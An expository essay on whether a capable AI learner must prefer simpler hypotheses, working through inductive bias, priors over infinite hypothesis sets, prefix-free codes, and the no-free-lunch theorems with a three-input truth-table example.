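# Must a Capable AI Use Occam's Razor, and Could That Be Proven?

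## What it would mean for an AI to need Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of the hypotheses that fit the data equally well. A hypothesis here is a rule or model that fits the observed data and predicts unobserved cases. The principle is named after William of Ockham, a medieval friar and philosopher, but the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2016) notes in *Occam's Razor* that Ockham stated none of the versions now in common use. Ockham's own rule was not to multiply entities beyond necessity.

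Scientists use Occam's razor to choose between theories. A machine that learns from examples faces the same kind of choice whenever it learns anything, so the razor has been influential in artificial intelligence. In *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, Goertzel (2020) notes that many theorists, from Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s onwards, have given it a central role in AI. Some go further and hold that general intelligence is compression, the finding of short descriptions, which would mean that every capable AI needs the razor. Bennett (2024) reports this view and rejects it.

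The claim that a capable AI must use Occam's razor combines three questions: whether a learner needs some preference among hypotheses, whether that preference has to be for simplicity, and whether anyone could prove either requirement for all intelligent agents.

### Six rows seen, two missing

Suppose a machine has to learn a function of three binary inputs. It has seen the correct output for six of the eight possible input combinations, and in all six the output equals the first input. It has not seen the two combinations in which the second and third inputs are both 1.

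| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Output seen | Copy | Off | On | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none | **0** | **0** | **1** | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | **1** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

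"Copy" repeats the first input in every row. The other three functions do the same unless inputs 2 and 3 are both 1. In that case, "Off" outputs 0, "On" outputs 1, and "Flip" reverses the first input. Of the 256 functions of three binary inputs, only these four fit the six observations, because there are only four ways to fill in the two unobserved rows.

Most people would guess Copy. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one hypothesis over another when both fit the data. A simplicity preference is an inductive bias that favours hypotheses ranked simpler on some stated measure. Generalization is accuracy on cases outside the training data, which here are the two missing rows. Copy generalizes perfectly if it is the true rule, but gets both rows wrong if the true rule is Flip.

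One way to express an inductive bias is a prior, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing data. Suppose Copy starts nine times as probable as each of the other three. The six observations eliminate 252 functions and don't change the relative probabilities of the four that remain, so Copy ends with a probability of three quarters. If all 256 functions had started equally probable, those four would also end equally probable, and the learner would give even odds on each missing row.

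Real problems have the same structure on a larger scale. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions of seven binary inputs, whose truth tables have 128 rows. When they revealed 64 rows, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64.

### The popular argument

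The case for the razor as a requirement on all learners usually goes something like this:

1. Data never determine the hypothesis. Many hypotheses fit whatever a learner has seen.
2. A learner must therefore have an inductive bias.
3. Only a bias towards simplicity generalizes. (This is the disputed step.)
4. So every capable learner uses Occam's razor.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter come close to saying that an AI needs Occam's razor. They write that an agent will usually have many hypotheses consistent with its observations, so it must use something beyond the observations to predict which are likely to be correct. The most common approach, they say, is to invoke Occam's razor.

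Step 1 is hard to dispute. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) calls it the underdetermination of induction, meaning that infinitely many patterns fit any data and only some of them predict what comes next. A learner that had seen all eight rows of the table would know the function but have nothing left to predict.

Step 2 holds for any learner that has to commit to one answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) ask why anyone should pick a single hypothesis instead of reporting the predictions of every plausible one that fits the data. Reporting them all would avoid step 2, and for the table it gives "0 or 1" for both missing rows. That answer doesn't overstate what the data show and needs no bias among the four hypotheses, but a machine that has to act on one of those rows still has to choose a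 value. The policy also has a hidden bias if someone uses "plausible" to exclude hypotheses that fit.

The bias that step 2 requires can be of any kind. A learner that favours Flip has as definite an inductive bias as one that favours Copy. Steps 1 and 2 don't involve simplicity, so step 3 has to introduce it, and the support offered for that step is often thin. Legg and Hutter remark that people generally consider the razor "the rational and intelligent thing to do", and that intelligence tests reward it. This is evidence about what people count as intelligent, not about whether simple hypotheses predict better. Dominitz and Manski say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses or environments are more likely to be true. Shalizi thinks experience flatly contradicts any hope that the truth is simple.

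Those objections apply to the defence of step 3 that assumes the world is simple. To judge the other defences, we need to be more precise about "simple", "uses" and the "must" in the conclusion that every capable learner must use the razor.

### What "simple" describes

When people talk about simplicity, they usually mean the simplicity of a single hypothesis. A hypothesis's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a given language or code. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given programming language. Both measures depend on the language used, called the reference language. In English, Copy is the shortest of the four rules because the others add an exception, but a language with a primitive word for Flip could reverse the order.

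Besides program length, Goertzel lists running time and various weighted mixtures of the two as measures of simplicity. These measures can rank the same hypotheses very differently. A hypothesis with a very short program may take very long to compute, as *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) points out, so a machine with a deadline might have good reason to pass over the shortest one.

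"Simple" can also describe a hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses a learner can output. A class is simpler when it has lower capacity, meaning it can fit arbitrary data less flexibly. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of all 256 functions can label the eight rows in every possible way, so its VC dimension is 8. A class containing only "copy input 1", "copy input 2" and "copy input 3" has a VC dimension of 1, because labelling two rows in every possible way takes at least four functions.

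A simple class can contain rules that are not simple. Suppose there are three Flip rules, one for each input, and each copies its own input but reverses it when the other two are both 1. This class also has three members and a VC dimension of 1, so its capacity is as low as that of the copying rules. Given the six observed rows, a learner restricted to the copying rules will output Copy, and one restricted to the flipping rules will output Flip. Each learner is left with exactly one hypothesis, but the two hypotheses contradict each other on both missing rows.

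Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that guarantees based on a class's low capacity still hold when every member of the class is complex. Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* reaches the same conclusion for computer programs: if a learner chooses from a small enough set of programs, it can have a high-probability bound on its error even when most of those programs are enormously long. The number of adjustable parameters does not reliably indicate capacity either. For example, the class of sine curves with adjustable frequency has only one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

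Finally, the learning system itself can be simple. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012) measures an agent by the number of bits in its code and data at the start of learning. A very short program can store every example it has seen and answer 0 to everything else. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a memorizing learner of this kind, taken from a standard textbook. On the truth table, this learner outputs Off, which is not the simplest fitting rule in any ordinary way of writing rules down. A much bigger system might pick Copy. So an AI's size or parameter count does not by itself show which hypotheses it favours.

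### What would count as using the razor

In the most literal sense, a system uses Occam's razor when its designers have written the rule into its code. They might have it score each hypothesis by its errors on the training data plus a penalty for complexity, which is called explicit regularization. Anyone with access to the code can check for this.

A preference can also come from the architecture or the training method without anyone intending it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn call this an implicit inductive bias. It becomes important when a learner interpolates, meaning that it fits its training data perfectly, noise included, because many hypotheses then fit equally well and something in the training procedure has to select one. Mingard and colleagues define this kind of bias exactly for neural networks. Researchers can set all of a network's parameters at random, record which function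 the network computes, and repeat this many times. The frequency of each function is the network's prior. Because this prior can be measured before training, whether it favours simple functions is an empirical question.

The weakest sense covers behaviour that merely looks like a preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, for which nearly everybody predicts 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter write that people reject it because they apply the razor, "perhaps unconsciously". That may be right, but a person who had seen the even numbers a thousand times and never seen that polynomial would also answer 10, from familiarity alone. Similarly, a learner that always copied the first input, whatever the data, would fill in the table exactly as a learner that prefers short rules would. To distinguish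 these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the task until they predict different answers.

This weak sense can make the popular argument true but empty. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that one could describe any inductive bias as a simplicity bias, since every bias narrows the possibilities. They call that reading overly cynical, but it shows why anyone who claims that all capable learners prefer simplicity has to choose a measure of simplicity before looking at what the learners prefer.

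Goertzel proposes a deliberately weaker principle, which he calls the Meta-Razor: an intelligent system should model the world so that the razor applies under *some* comprehensible measure of simplicity. He accepts the drawback that two intelligent systems might then use different measures and rank the same hypotheses in incompatible ways.

### How strong is the "must"?

The strongest reading is that no learner can succeed without a simplicity preference. This is false for a single task. If Flip is the true rule, a learner built to answer Flip gets both missing rows right. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a player wins a ten-dollar note each round by saying "Yes", until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live, which Legg and Hutter reasonably attribute to luck. A proof of the strong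 reading would therefore have to define success over a range of tasks, so that luck on one of them does not count, and then show that every learner lacking the preference falls short. A single capable learner without the preference would refute the claim.

A more modest reading makes simplicity necessary for a *guarantee* of success. The best-known guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which means that the learner's error is small with high probability, whatever the distribution of examples. Sterkenburg treats the "must" as a matter of means and ends, so anyone who wants a certain guarantee must do what it requires. A proof has to specify the guarantee and show that every learner with that guarantee also meets the simplicity condition. Showing that simple learners get the guarantee is not enough, since other learners might get it too.

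Even a complete proof of this kind would leave two gaps. First, it would apply only to those who want the guarantee, and Sterkenburg concedes that how much they should want it depends on the problem and on what they already know about it. Second, Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that these guarantees cover the worst case over all distributions, so a learner without one may still do well on the distributions it actually encounters.

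On the last reading, learners without the razor can succeed but take longer. Shalizi favours the idea, which he credits to the philosopher Kevin Kelly, that sticking to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence leads an inquirer to the truth faster, even if the truth turns out to be complicated. A proof would have to specify how to measure speed (by examples, computing time or retracted conclusions) and show that departing from the razor never makes a learner faster and sometimes makes it slower. Shalizi does not find the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" in the existing theorems compelling, though he expects this problem to be solvable.

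Each of these proofs would also need a definition of "capable", and that definition could already contain the conclusion. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their numerical measure averages an agent's performance over environments and gives the simpler ones more weight, so an agent suited to simple environments scores well partly because of the weighting. A proof that all capable agents need the razor would have to use a measure of capability that does not favour simple worlds, or include a separate argument that the worlds agents live in are simple.

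## Why every prior over infinitely many hypotheses must eventually favour simpler ones

The shortest proof of Occam's razor applies to any agent whose beliefs are probabilities, however badly the agent performs, so it needs no definition of "capable". Checking the proof takes little more than adding fractions. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is much weaker than the principle people have in mind when they choose between theories.

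### The counting argument

If hypotheses are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can both be true, their probabilities sum to at most one. So at most ten of them can have a probability of 1/10 or more, since eleven would sum to at least 1.1. In general, at most n hypotheses can have a probability of 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would sum to at least (n + 1)/n.

Suppose infinitely many hypotheses are sorted into complexity levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with only finitely many at each level. If complexity is length in bits, for example, level 5 holds at most 32 hypotheses, because there are only 32 strings of five bits. The hypotheses must then spread over infinitely many levels. At most a million of them can have a probability of one in a million or more, so above some level every hypothesis has a probability below one in a million. The same reasoning works for any positive threshold,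 so the largest probability at a level tends to zero as complexity grows.

It follows that any hypothesis with a positive probability is more probable than all sufficiently complex ones. If Copy, the rule from the truth table that repeats the first input, has a probability of 1/1000, at most 999 other hypotheses can be as probable or more so. Every hypothesis more complex than all of those is less probable than Copy. A learner could treat the 256 functions of three binary inputs as equally probable, but it could not give the same positive probability to each of infinitely many hypotheses.

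In August 2010 the pseudonymous writer Unknowns published a version of this argument, *A Proof of Occam's Razor*, on the forum LessWrong. Unknowns assumed a language with finitely many words, hypotheses of finite length, and a whole-number measure of complexity with finitely many hypotheses at each level. The proof shows that, as complexity increases, the average probability of the hypotheses at each level must eventually fall below the average at any given lower level.

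Qiaochu Yuan gave a more general version in a comment on *Against Occam's Razor*, by zulupineapple (2018). Yuan assumed only that the hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that their probabilities sum to one. Far enough along the list, the total probability of all the remaining hypotheses is as small as you like.

### What the proof takes for granted

The hypotheses have to exclude one another. The statements "the first toss lands heads", "the second toss lands heads" and so on can all be true at once, so infinitely many of them can each have a probability of one half.

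The argument also works only if the hypotheses can be listed one by one. If a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, the possible biases can't all be listed, and an agent can spread its belief evenly over them, giving each exact value a probability of zero. This exception matters less for a machine that writes its hypotheses as finite strings of symbols, because all such strings can be put in one list.

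Some theories of probability drop the requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive hypotheses sum to the probability that one of them is true. An agent using such a theory could assign probabilities as if for a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but some number is certain to win. No number is more probable than any other, so the agent favours none of them.

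*Blunt Razor*, a 2023 LessWrong post, derives the same crude razor from similar assumptions. Its author later added that the proof fails if probabilities can be infinitesimal, and no longer thought the observation valuable because it seemed to reflect the mathematical tools more than anything fundamental. That judgement may be too harsh, since nearly everyone uses ordinary probabilities. Still, the theorem does not apply to a learner that outputs one fitting rule without assigning probabilities to the others.

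### How little follows

The proof assumes almost nothing about complexity. Yuan remarks that the word "can mean absolutely anything" here, because the argument works for any numbering of the hypotheses. The theorem holds whether Copy comes before or after Flip (which reverses the first input in the two unseen rows), so it gives no reason to prefer Copy.

If you take a prior that favours simple hypotheses and shuffle the probabilities of the first million in any way, the total is still one and the tail is unchanged, so the theorem still holds. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain how a prior ranks any finite set of hypotheses.

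A prior can favour longer hypotheses up to some length before it starts to favour shorter ones. For example, if every string of bits is a separate hypothesis, each extra bit could double a hypothesis's probability up to 20 bits and divide it by four after that. These probabilities sum to one if the 20-bit hypotheses have a combined probability of three sevenths.

| Length in bits | Number of hypotheses | Probability of each, relative to a 1-bit hypothesis | Share of all probability |
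|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.00004% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 262,144 | 10.7% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 42.9% |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 131,072 | 21.4% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.5 | 0.04% |

The theorem holds here, because the probabilities fall after 20 bits, and from 30 bits onwards every hypothesis is less probable than the two shortest. But an agent that never works with hypotheses longer than 20 bits will violate Occam's razor whenever it compares two of different lengths. Suppose Copy takes 8 bits to write and Flip takes 12, and both fit the six observed rows. The agent then treats Flip as sixteen times as probable as Copy.

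A designer could move the peak from 20 bits to a length that no physical memory could hold. In reply to Yuan, zulupineapple makes the same point, arguing that the theorem is true but "a bit of a technicality", because people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and a prior on those can be "arbitrarily un-Occamian".

The eventual preference for simpler hypotheses is weaker than it sounds. For any given hypothesis, there is some level of complexity beyond which every other hypothesis is less probable, but there need not be a level beyond which shorter hypotheses are always more probable than longer ones. A prior could make each 2-bit hypothesis ten times as probable as each 1-bit one, each 4-bit hypothesis ten times as probable as each 3-bit one, and so on for ever, provided that the probabilities shrink fast enough from one pair of lengths to the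 next.

The theorem doesn't determine how quickly probability must fall as complexity increases. Giving the hypothesis at position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) or 2⁻ⁱ makes the probabilities sum to one in both cases, but the hundredth hypothesis gets about one in ten thousand under the first prior and less than one in 10³⁰ under the second. Agents with these two priors would need very different amounts of evidence to accept the same complex hypothesis.

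The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys faced the same gap decades before the forum posts. He wanted to give prior probabilities to all possible scientific laws, and he saw that infinitely many rival laws could not share the probability equally. His simplicity postulate gives simpler laws higher priors. In a seminar handout on the philosopher Elliott Sober's discussion of the postulate, Fleig-Goldstein illustrates it with polynomial curves, which could get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on as their degree increases. The handout's main objection is that Jeffreys gives no argument for putting the simple laws first. He seems to have thought that learning from experience would be impossible otherwise. The series has to shrink because the priors must sum to one, but that requirement doesn't explain why straight lines should get a higher prior than cubics, since swapping their priors would leave the sum unchanged.

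### Could a mind prefer complexity?

An anti-Occamian prior gives more complex hypotheses more probability. A prior over infinitely many hypotheses cannot do this at every level of complexity without being incoherent, meaning that it breaks the rules of probability. If any hypothesis had positive probability, infinitely many more complex ones would each have at least as much, and the probabilities would sum to more than one.

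Favouring complex hypotheses breaks no rule of probability when the list of hypotheses is finite. An agent could use the rising part of the table above, drop everything longer than 20 bits, and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. It could then update on evidence with the same arithmetic as any other agent. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has devised a learner with a similar bias. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* describes this "Anti-Occam" algorithm as considering only the most complex hypotheses.

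Such a mind can even learn. As zulupineapple notes, all priors work "eventually", unless they give too many hypotheses a probability of zero. But a bad prior makes learning slower. Suppose one of the two 1-bit hypotheses in the table is true, and every observation eliminates half of its rivals' remaining probability. The true hypothesis starts at about one in 1.3 trillion, so it takes about forty observations to reach even odds. A learner that initially gave it a probability of one quarter would need two.

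Forty observations may be easy to get, for instance if a machine reads millions of examples a day. But the truth table has only eight rows, and after seeing six of them the anti-Occamian learner still bets on Flip.

The probability axioms don't rule out the anti-Occamian agent, so anyone who thinks it must fail has to appeal to something about the world or the task. That doesn't make the agent a good predictor in our world. The label "anti-Occamian" is also doubtful, because it assumes that the person describing the agent has the right measure of complexity. The agent might use a language in which its favourite hypotheses are the short ones, and a standard result from coding theory guarantees that such a language exists.

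### A code for every prior

In a prefix-free code, every hypothesis has its own string of bits, called a codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another. This lets a reader decode a run of codewords without separators. If the codewords are 0, 10 and 110, the run 110010 can only split into 110, 0 and 10.

The lengths of the codewords have to stay within a budget. A codeword of L bits uses up a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of all possible continuing bit strings, namely the ones that start with it. No two codewords can share any of these strings, so the fractions sum to at most one. The Kraft inequality states this limit and adds the converse, that any list of lengths within the budget belongs to some prefix-free code. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, this is why code lengths can double as a prior: a hypothesis with a codeword of L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, and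 shorter codewords mean higher weights. (The weights may sum to less than one, in which case some of the budget is unspent.)

Any prior can also be converted into a code. A hypothesis with probability p gets a codeword whose length L is log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so each weight 2⁻ᴸ is at most p and more than half of p. The weights therefore sum to at most one, which guarantees that a code with these lengths exists.

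Suppose an agent considers only three of the functions that fit the truth table. It gives Flip a probability of 0.5, Off (which outputs 0 in both unseen rows) 0.3, and Copy 0.2.

| Hypothesis | Prior | log₂(1/p) | Code length | Codeword | Weight from the code | Prior divided by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Off | 0.3 | 1.74 | 2 bits | 10 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
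| Copy | 0.2 | 2.32 | 3 bits | 110 | 0.125 | 1.6 |

In this code, Flip is the simplest hypothesis and Copy is the most complex. If simplicity is measured by codeword length, the agent follows Occam's razor, and its probabilities match those implied by the code lengths to within a factor of two.

In *The Wrong Razor* (2026), Bennett states the general result that, on any finite hypothesis class, every strictly positive prior is within a factor of two of an Occam prior for some prefix-free code. A strictly positive prior gives no hypothesis a probability of zero, which would require an infinitely long codeword. Bennett uses the result to argue for replacing simplicity with "weakness", a measure of how many further commitments a correct policy leaves open.

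The rounding argument also works for infinite lists, so it covers the prior that peaked at 20 bits. In the code built from that prior, each of the original 20-bit hypotheses gets a 22-bit codeword, and the two 1-bit hypotheses get 41-bit codewords. An agent that violated Occam's razor in the old language therefore follows it in the new one with the same beliefs.

### Choosing the code after the prior

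Any agent with a strictly positive prior over a list of hypotheses can therefore be said to use Occam's razor, as long as the person making the claim can choose the code after seeing the prior. But this claim doesn't help predict how an agent will fill in a missing row, because it holds equally for an agent that bets on Copy and one that bets on Flip. Goertzel's Meta-Razor avoids this problem only because it requires a *comprehensible* measure of simplicity, without which nearly any prior would qualify.

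Even if we exclude contrived codes like the one above and define simplicity as brevity in a reasonable language, how simple a hypothesis is can still depend on which reasonable language we choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a circle, whose equation has fewer terms in polar coordinates (r = a) than in Cartesian ones (x² + y² = a²). The article adds that stipulating one language would not explain why anyone should measure simplicity in that language.

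Another response is to count the codebook as part of the description. This seems fair, since a code tailored to an arbitrary prior over a million hypotheses needs a table with a million entries. It penalizes a prior made up of many arbitrary preferences, but it barely penalizes the prior that peaks at 20 bits, which took two sentences to define. The codebook's length also depends on the language used to write it.

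Solomonoff's theory of induction uses a universal programming language, which can express every computable hypothesis, but the theory doesn't specify which universal language to use. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes this as the theory's main limitation, since someone could choose the language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data.

If we measure simplicity from the start by length in the original bit strings, then "every coherent agent prefers shorter hypotheses" is a definite claim, and the prior that peaks at 20 bits is a counterexample.

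## Why logic alone cannot single out the simpler hypothesis

The probability axioms allow an agent to bet on Flip, so an argument against that bet would most naturally come from experience. Scientists have long preferred simple theories, and many of those theories have predicted well, which seems like a good reason to keep preferring them.

### Hume's problem

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, divide his argument into two parts. Deduction cannot justify such inferences, because we can suppose without contradiction that they will always, or usually, fail from now on. Experience cannot justify them either, because arguing that they will work since they have worked so far is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved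 ones, which makes the argument circular.

Defending the razor by its track record is circular in the same way. Suppose simple hypotheses have beaten complex ones in all of a thousand contests. This record fits the rule "simple hypotheses win", but it also fits "simple hypotheses win the first thousand contests and lose all the others". Someone who expects the simple hypothesis to win contest 1,001 has chosen the first rule over the second, presumably because it is simpler.

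So the record supports the razor only for people who already expect past patterns to continue. Someone who expects every long run to reverse would take the same thousand results as a sign that complex hypotheses will soon start to do better. That person has predicted very badly so far, but by their own rule a long run of failures is a reason to expect success.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert gave the deductive half of Hume's argument a mathematical form in his no-free-lunch theorems. He counts a learner's errors only on inputs outside the training data, since a lookup table can reproduce the rest. He then averages the error over all possible targets (a target is the true function from inputs to outputs), with equal weight on each. With two possible outputs, every learning algorithm has an average error of exactly one half. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in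 Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the version for any number of outputs. With ten, every algorithm gets nine in ten unseen cases wrong on average.

The truth table with two missing rows is small enough to check by hand. The table below shows the number of errors for each possible guess against each of the four remaining targets, and the average for each guess under three sets of weights.

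| Guess | Errors if Copy is true | If Off is true | If On is true | If Flip is true | Average, equal weights | Average, 0.7 on Copy | Average, 0.7 on Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Off | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| On | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flip | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If the four possible targets are weighted equally, every guess averages one error across the two rows, however the learner arrived at it. Each guess is right on both rows for one target, wrong on both for another, and right on one row for the other two.

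If Copy has a weight of 0.7 and the other three targets have 0.1 each, guessing Copy averages 0.4 errors and guessing Flip averages 1.6. If Flip has the 0.7 instead, the two averages swap. The error counts on the left of the table stay the same throughout, so the averages change only because the weights do.

Wolpert counts errors only on examples the learner has not seen, whereas learning theory usually tests a learner on newly drawn examples, which may include ones it has already seen. In the truth table, one error in the two missing rows is an error rate of one half by Wolpert's measure, but one eighth if all eight rows count equally.

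The difference between the two expected error rates nearly disappears in bigger problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, where every input is equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, the two rates differ by less than about one in a million. So the theorem can't be dismissed as a product of how errors are counted, and most of the dispute has been about the equal weights.

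### What the equal weights assume

Wolpert took his result to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, for example, a researcher tests several methods on held-back data and keeps the one that scores best. In his view, this has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, where the researcher keeps the method that scores worst.

The usual objection is that equal weights amount to assuming nothing can be learned, since each missing row stays at even odds whatever the other rows contain. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a learner with equal weights who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would think a green sky just as likely tomorrow as a blue one. All learners unsurprisingly do equally badly in a world like that.

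Wolpert replied that other weights might favour one algorithm, but just as many sets of weights favour its rival, so anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the true weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting sets of weights in this way treats them all as equally likely, which makes the disputed assumption again, this time about the weights. They also see no reason to think that learning problems arise according to any probability distribution, let alone a uniform one, and they put the burden of proof on Wolpert.

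Critics of Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem are right that it doesn't show all algorithms to be equivalent, and Wolpert himself never claimed that they perform equally well in practice. But their objection doesn't refute his more modest claim that no one can rule out a patternless universe by reasoning alone. A purely logical proof that simple hypotheses predict better would have to rule out such a universe.

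Another version does not rely on averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for any fixed rule that takes data and returns a conclusion, there is some situation in which that rule does badly and another rule does well. In a standard textbook version, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a target on which its expected error is above one quarter, although another learner would make no errors on that target.

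The philosopher Gordon Belot has proved similar results for computable methods of predicting an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Every such method has what he calls an evil twin, another method that does well only in situations where the first does not.

This version confirms that every learner needs an inductive bias, but it gives no reason to prefer a bias towards simplicity. Learners that prefer simple hypotheses fail in some situations, and so do learners that prefer complex ones.

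### Putting the weight on structure

Lattimore and Hutter keep the averaging but change the weights to the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to functions that shorter programs can compute. They prove that some algorithm does better than chance under this prior.

In their theorem each input is a string of n bits, and the learner knows the correct output for all inputs except some fixed number k. If n is large enough, there is an algorithm with an average error below one half on the k hidden cases. The proof relies on a single very simple function, the one that outputs 1 for every input:

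1. The program for this function is so short that its weight never drops below some fixed amount, however large n becomes.
2. If every output in the training data is 1, the algorithm guesses 1 for the hidden cases as well. It makes no errors if the constant function is the target.
3. Other functions could have produced the same training data, with at least one 0 among the hidden cases. There are only 2ᵏ − 1 of them, and their weights shrink towards zero as n grows.
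4. For any other training data, the algorithm only has to break even. It can do so by always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, since the average errors of these two policies add up to one and the better of them is therefore no worse than chance.

The algorithm gains a little on the constant function and loses almost nothing on other functions. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because the gain over chance might be tiny.

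Unequal weights alone are not enough to produce such a gain. In the truth table, suppose Copy and Flip each have a weight of 0.4, and Off and On each have a weight of 0.1. Every guess still averages exactly one error, because each missing row is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that other researchers have found families of unequal weights with this kind of symmetry. The Solomonoff prior lacks the symmetry, so it can favour one algorithm over another.

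The theorem is a much more general version of the column with 0.7 on Copy. If simple targets have enough extra weight, a learner that favors simple guesses will do better. Someone who doubts the razor can accept this and still ask why simple targets should get the extra weight.

Lattimore and Hutter offer two reasons for giving simpler hypotheses more weight. Equal weights go against intuition, and experimental scientists already favour simple hypotheses because lookup tables tend to predict poorly. Both are reasons to expect the future to resemble the past, so Hume's argument applies to them.

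They also argue that a learner loses little by ignoring functions without structure. Almost all functions are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the full list of a function's outputs can produce that list, and learning one is like predicting coin flips. This is a sensible way to decide what to build a machine for, but the case for the razor then holds only if the machine's problems have short descriptions. Real data do seem to have a good deal of structure, but people had to find that out by looking at the data.

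It also doesn't choose between Copy and Flip. Both are structured, and each takes one short sentence to state in English.

### Guarantees relative to a chosen bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms without putting weights on targets. They accept that any fixed rule from data to conclusions has a bias, but point out that many standard methods need a second input besides the data, such as a hypothesis class or a prior, through which the user supplies the bias. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever bias it receives.

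Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis in a class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the class has N hypotheses and the n training examples are drawn independently from one source, then whatever that source is, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis is at most √(ln N / (2n)) above that of the best hypothesis in the class. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this bound is less than two percentage points.

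The opposite method picks the hypothesis with the *most* training errors. By the same mathematics, its expected error is within two percentage points of that of the worst hypothesis in the class. So once someone has chosen the class, there is a proven reason to prefer the method that picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this result is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, which gives both methods the same average error. A problem can have far more possible inputs than training examples and still have enough examples to make the guarantee tight. If all targets have equal weight, both the best and worst hypotheses in the class can then be expected to have an error close to one half. Getting within two percentage points of the best hypothesis therefore gives almost no benefit.

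The guarantee depends on how many hypotheses the class contains, so the class of three copying rules and the class of three flipping rules get the same bound. The guarantee therefore supports Copy in the first class as strongly as Flip in the second.

A learner that uses a prior is in a similar position. If its prior puts 0.7 on Copy, its expected number of errors from guessing Copy is 0.4, and guessing Copy is the best policy according to that prior. A learner with 0.7 on Flip has the same justification for guessing Flip. In later work, Sterkenburg says more generally that a method can have a justification relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification of the form "works well whenever".

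The user therefore has to justify the choice of class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical slip. Sober argued that every inference from data needs some assumption, but that it doesn't follow that all inferences need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. For example, an engineer might restrict a learner to rules that copy one input because she knows that the circuit under test has only one live input. Her assumption is about that one circuit, and she can check it.

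But her knowledge of the circuit comes from earlier observations, and her inferences from them needed their own assumptions, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling, because no single untestable assumption has to support every inference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter, and conclude that fully justifying a learning algorithm's output comes down to Hume's original problem.

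Still, this seems a fair description of how people use learning algorithms. They bring local knowledge to each problem and rarely appeal to the uniformity of nature.

 

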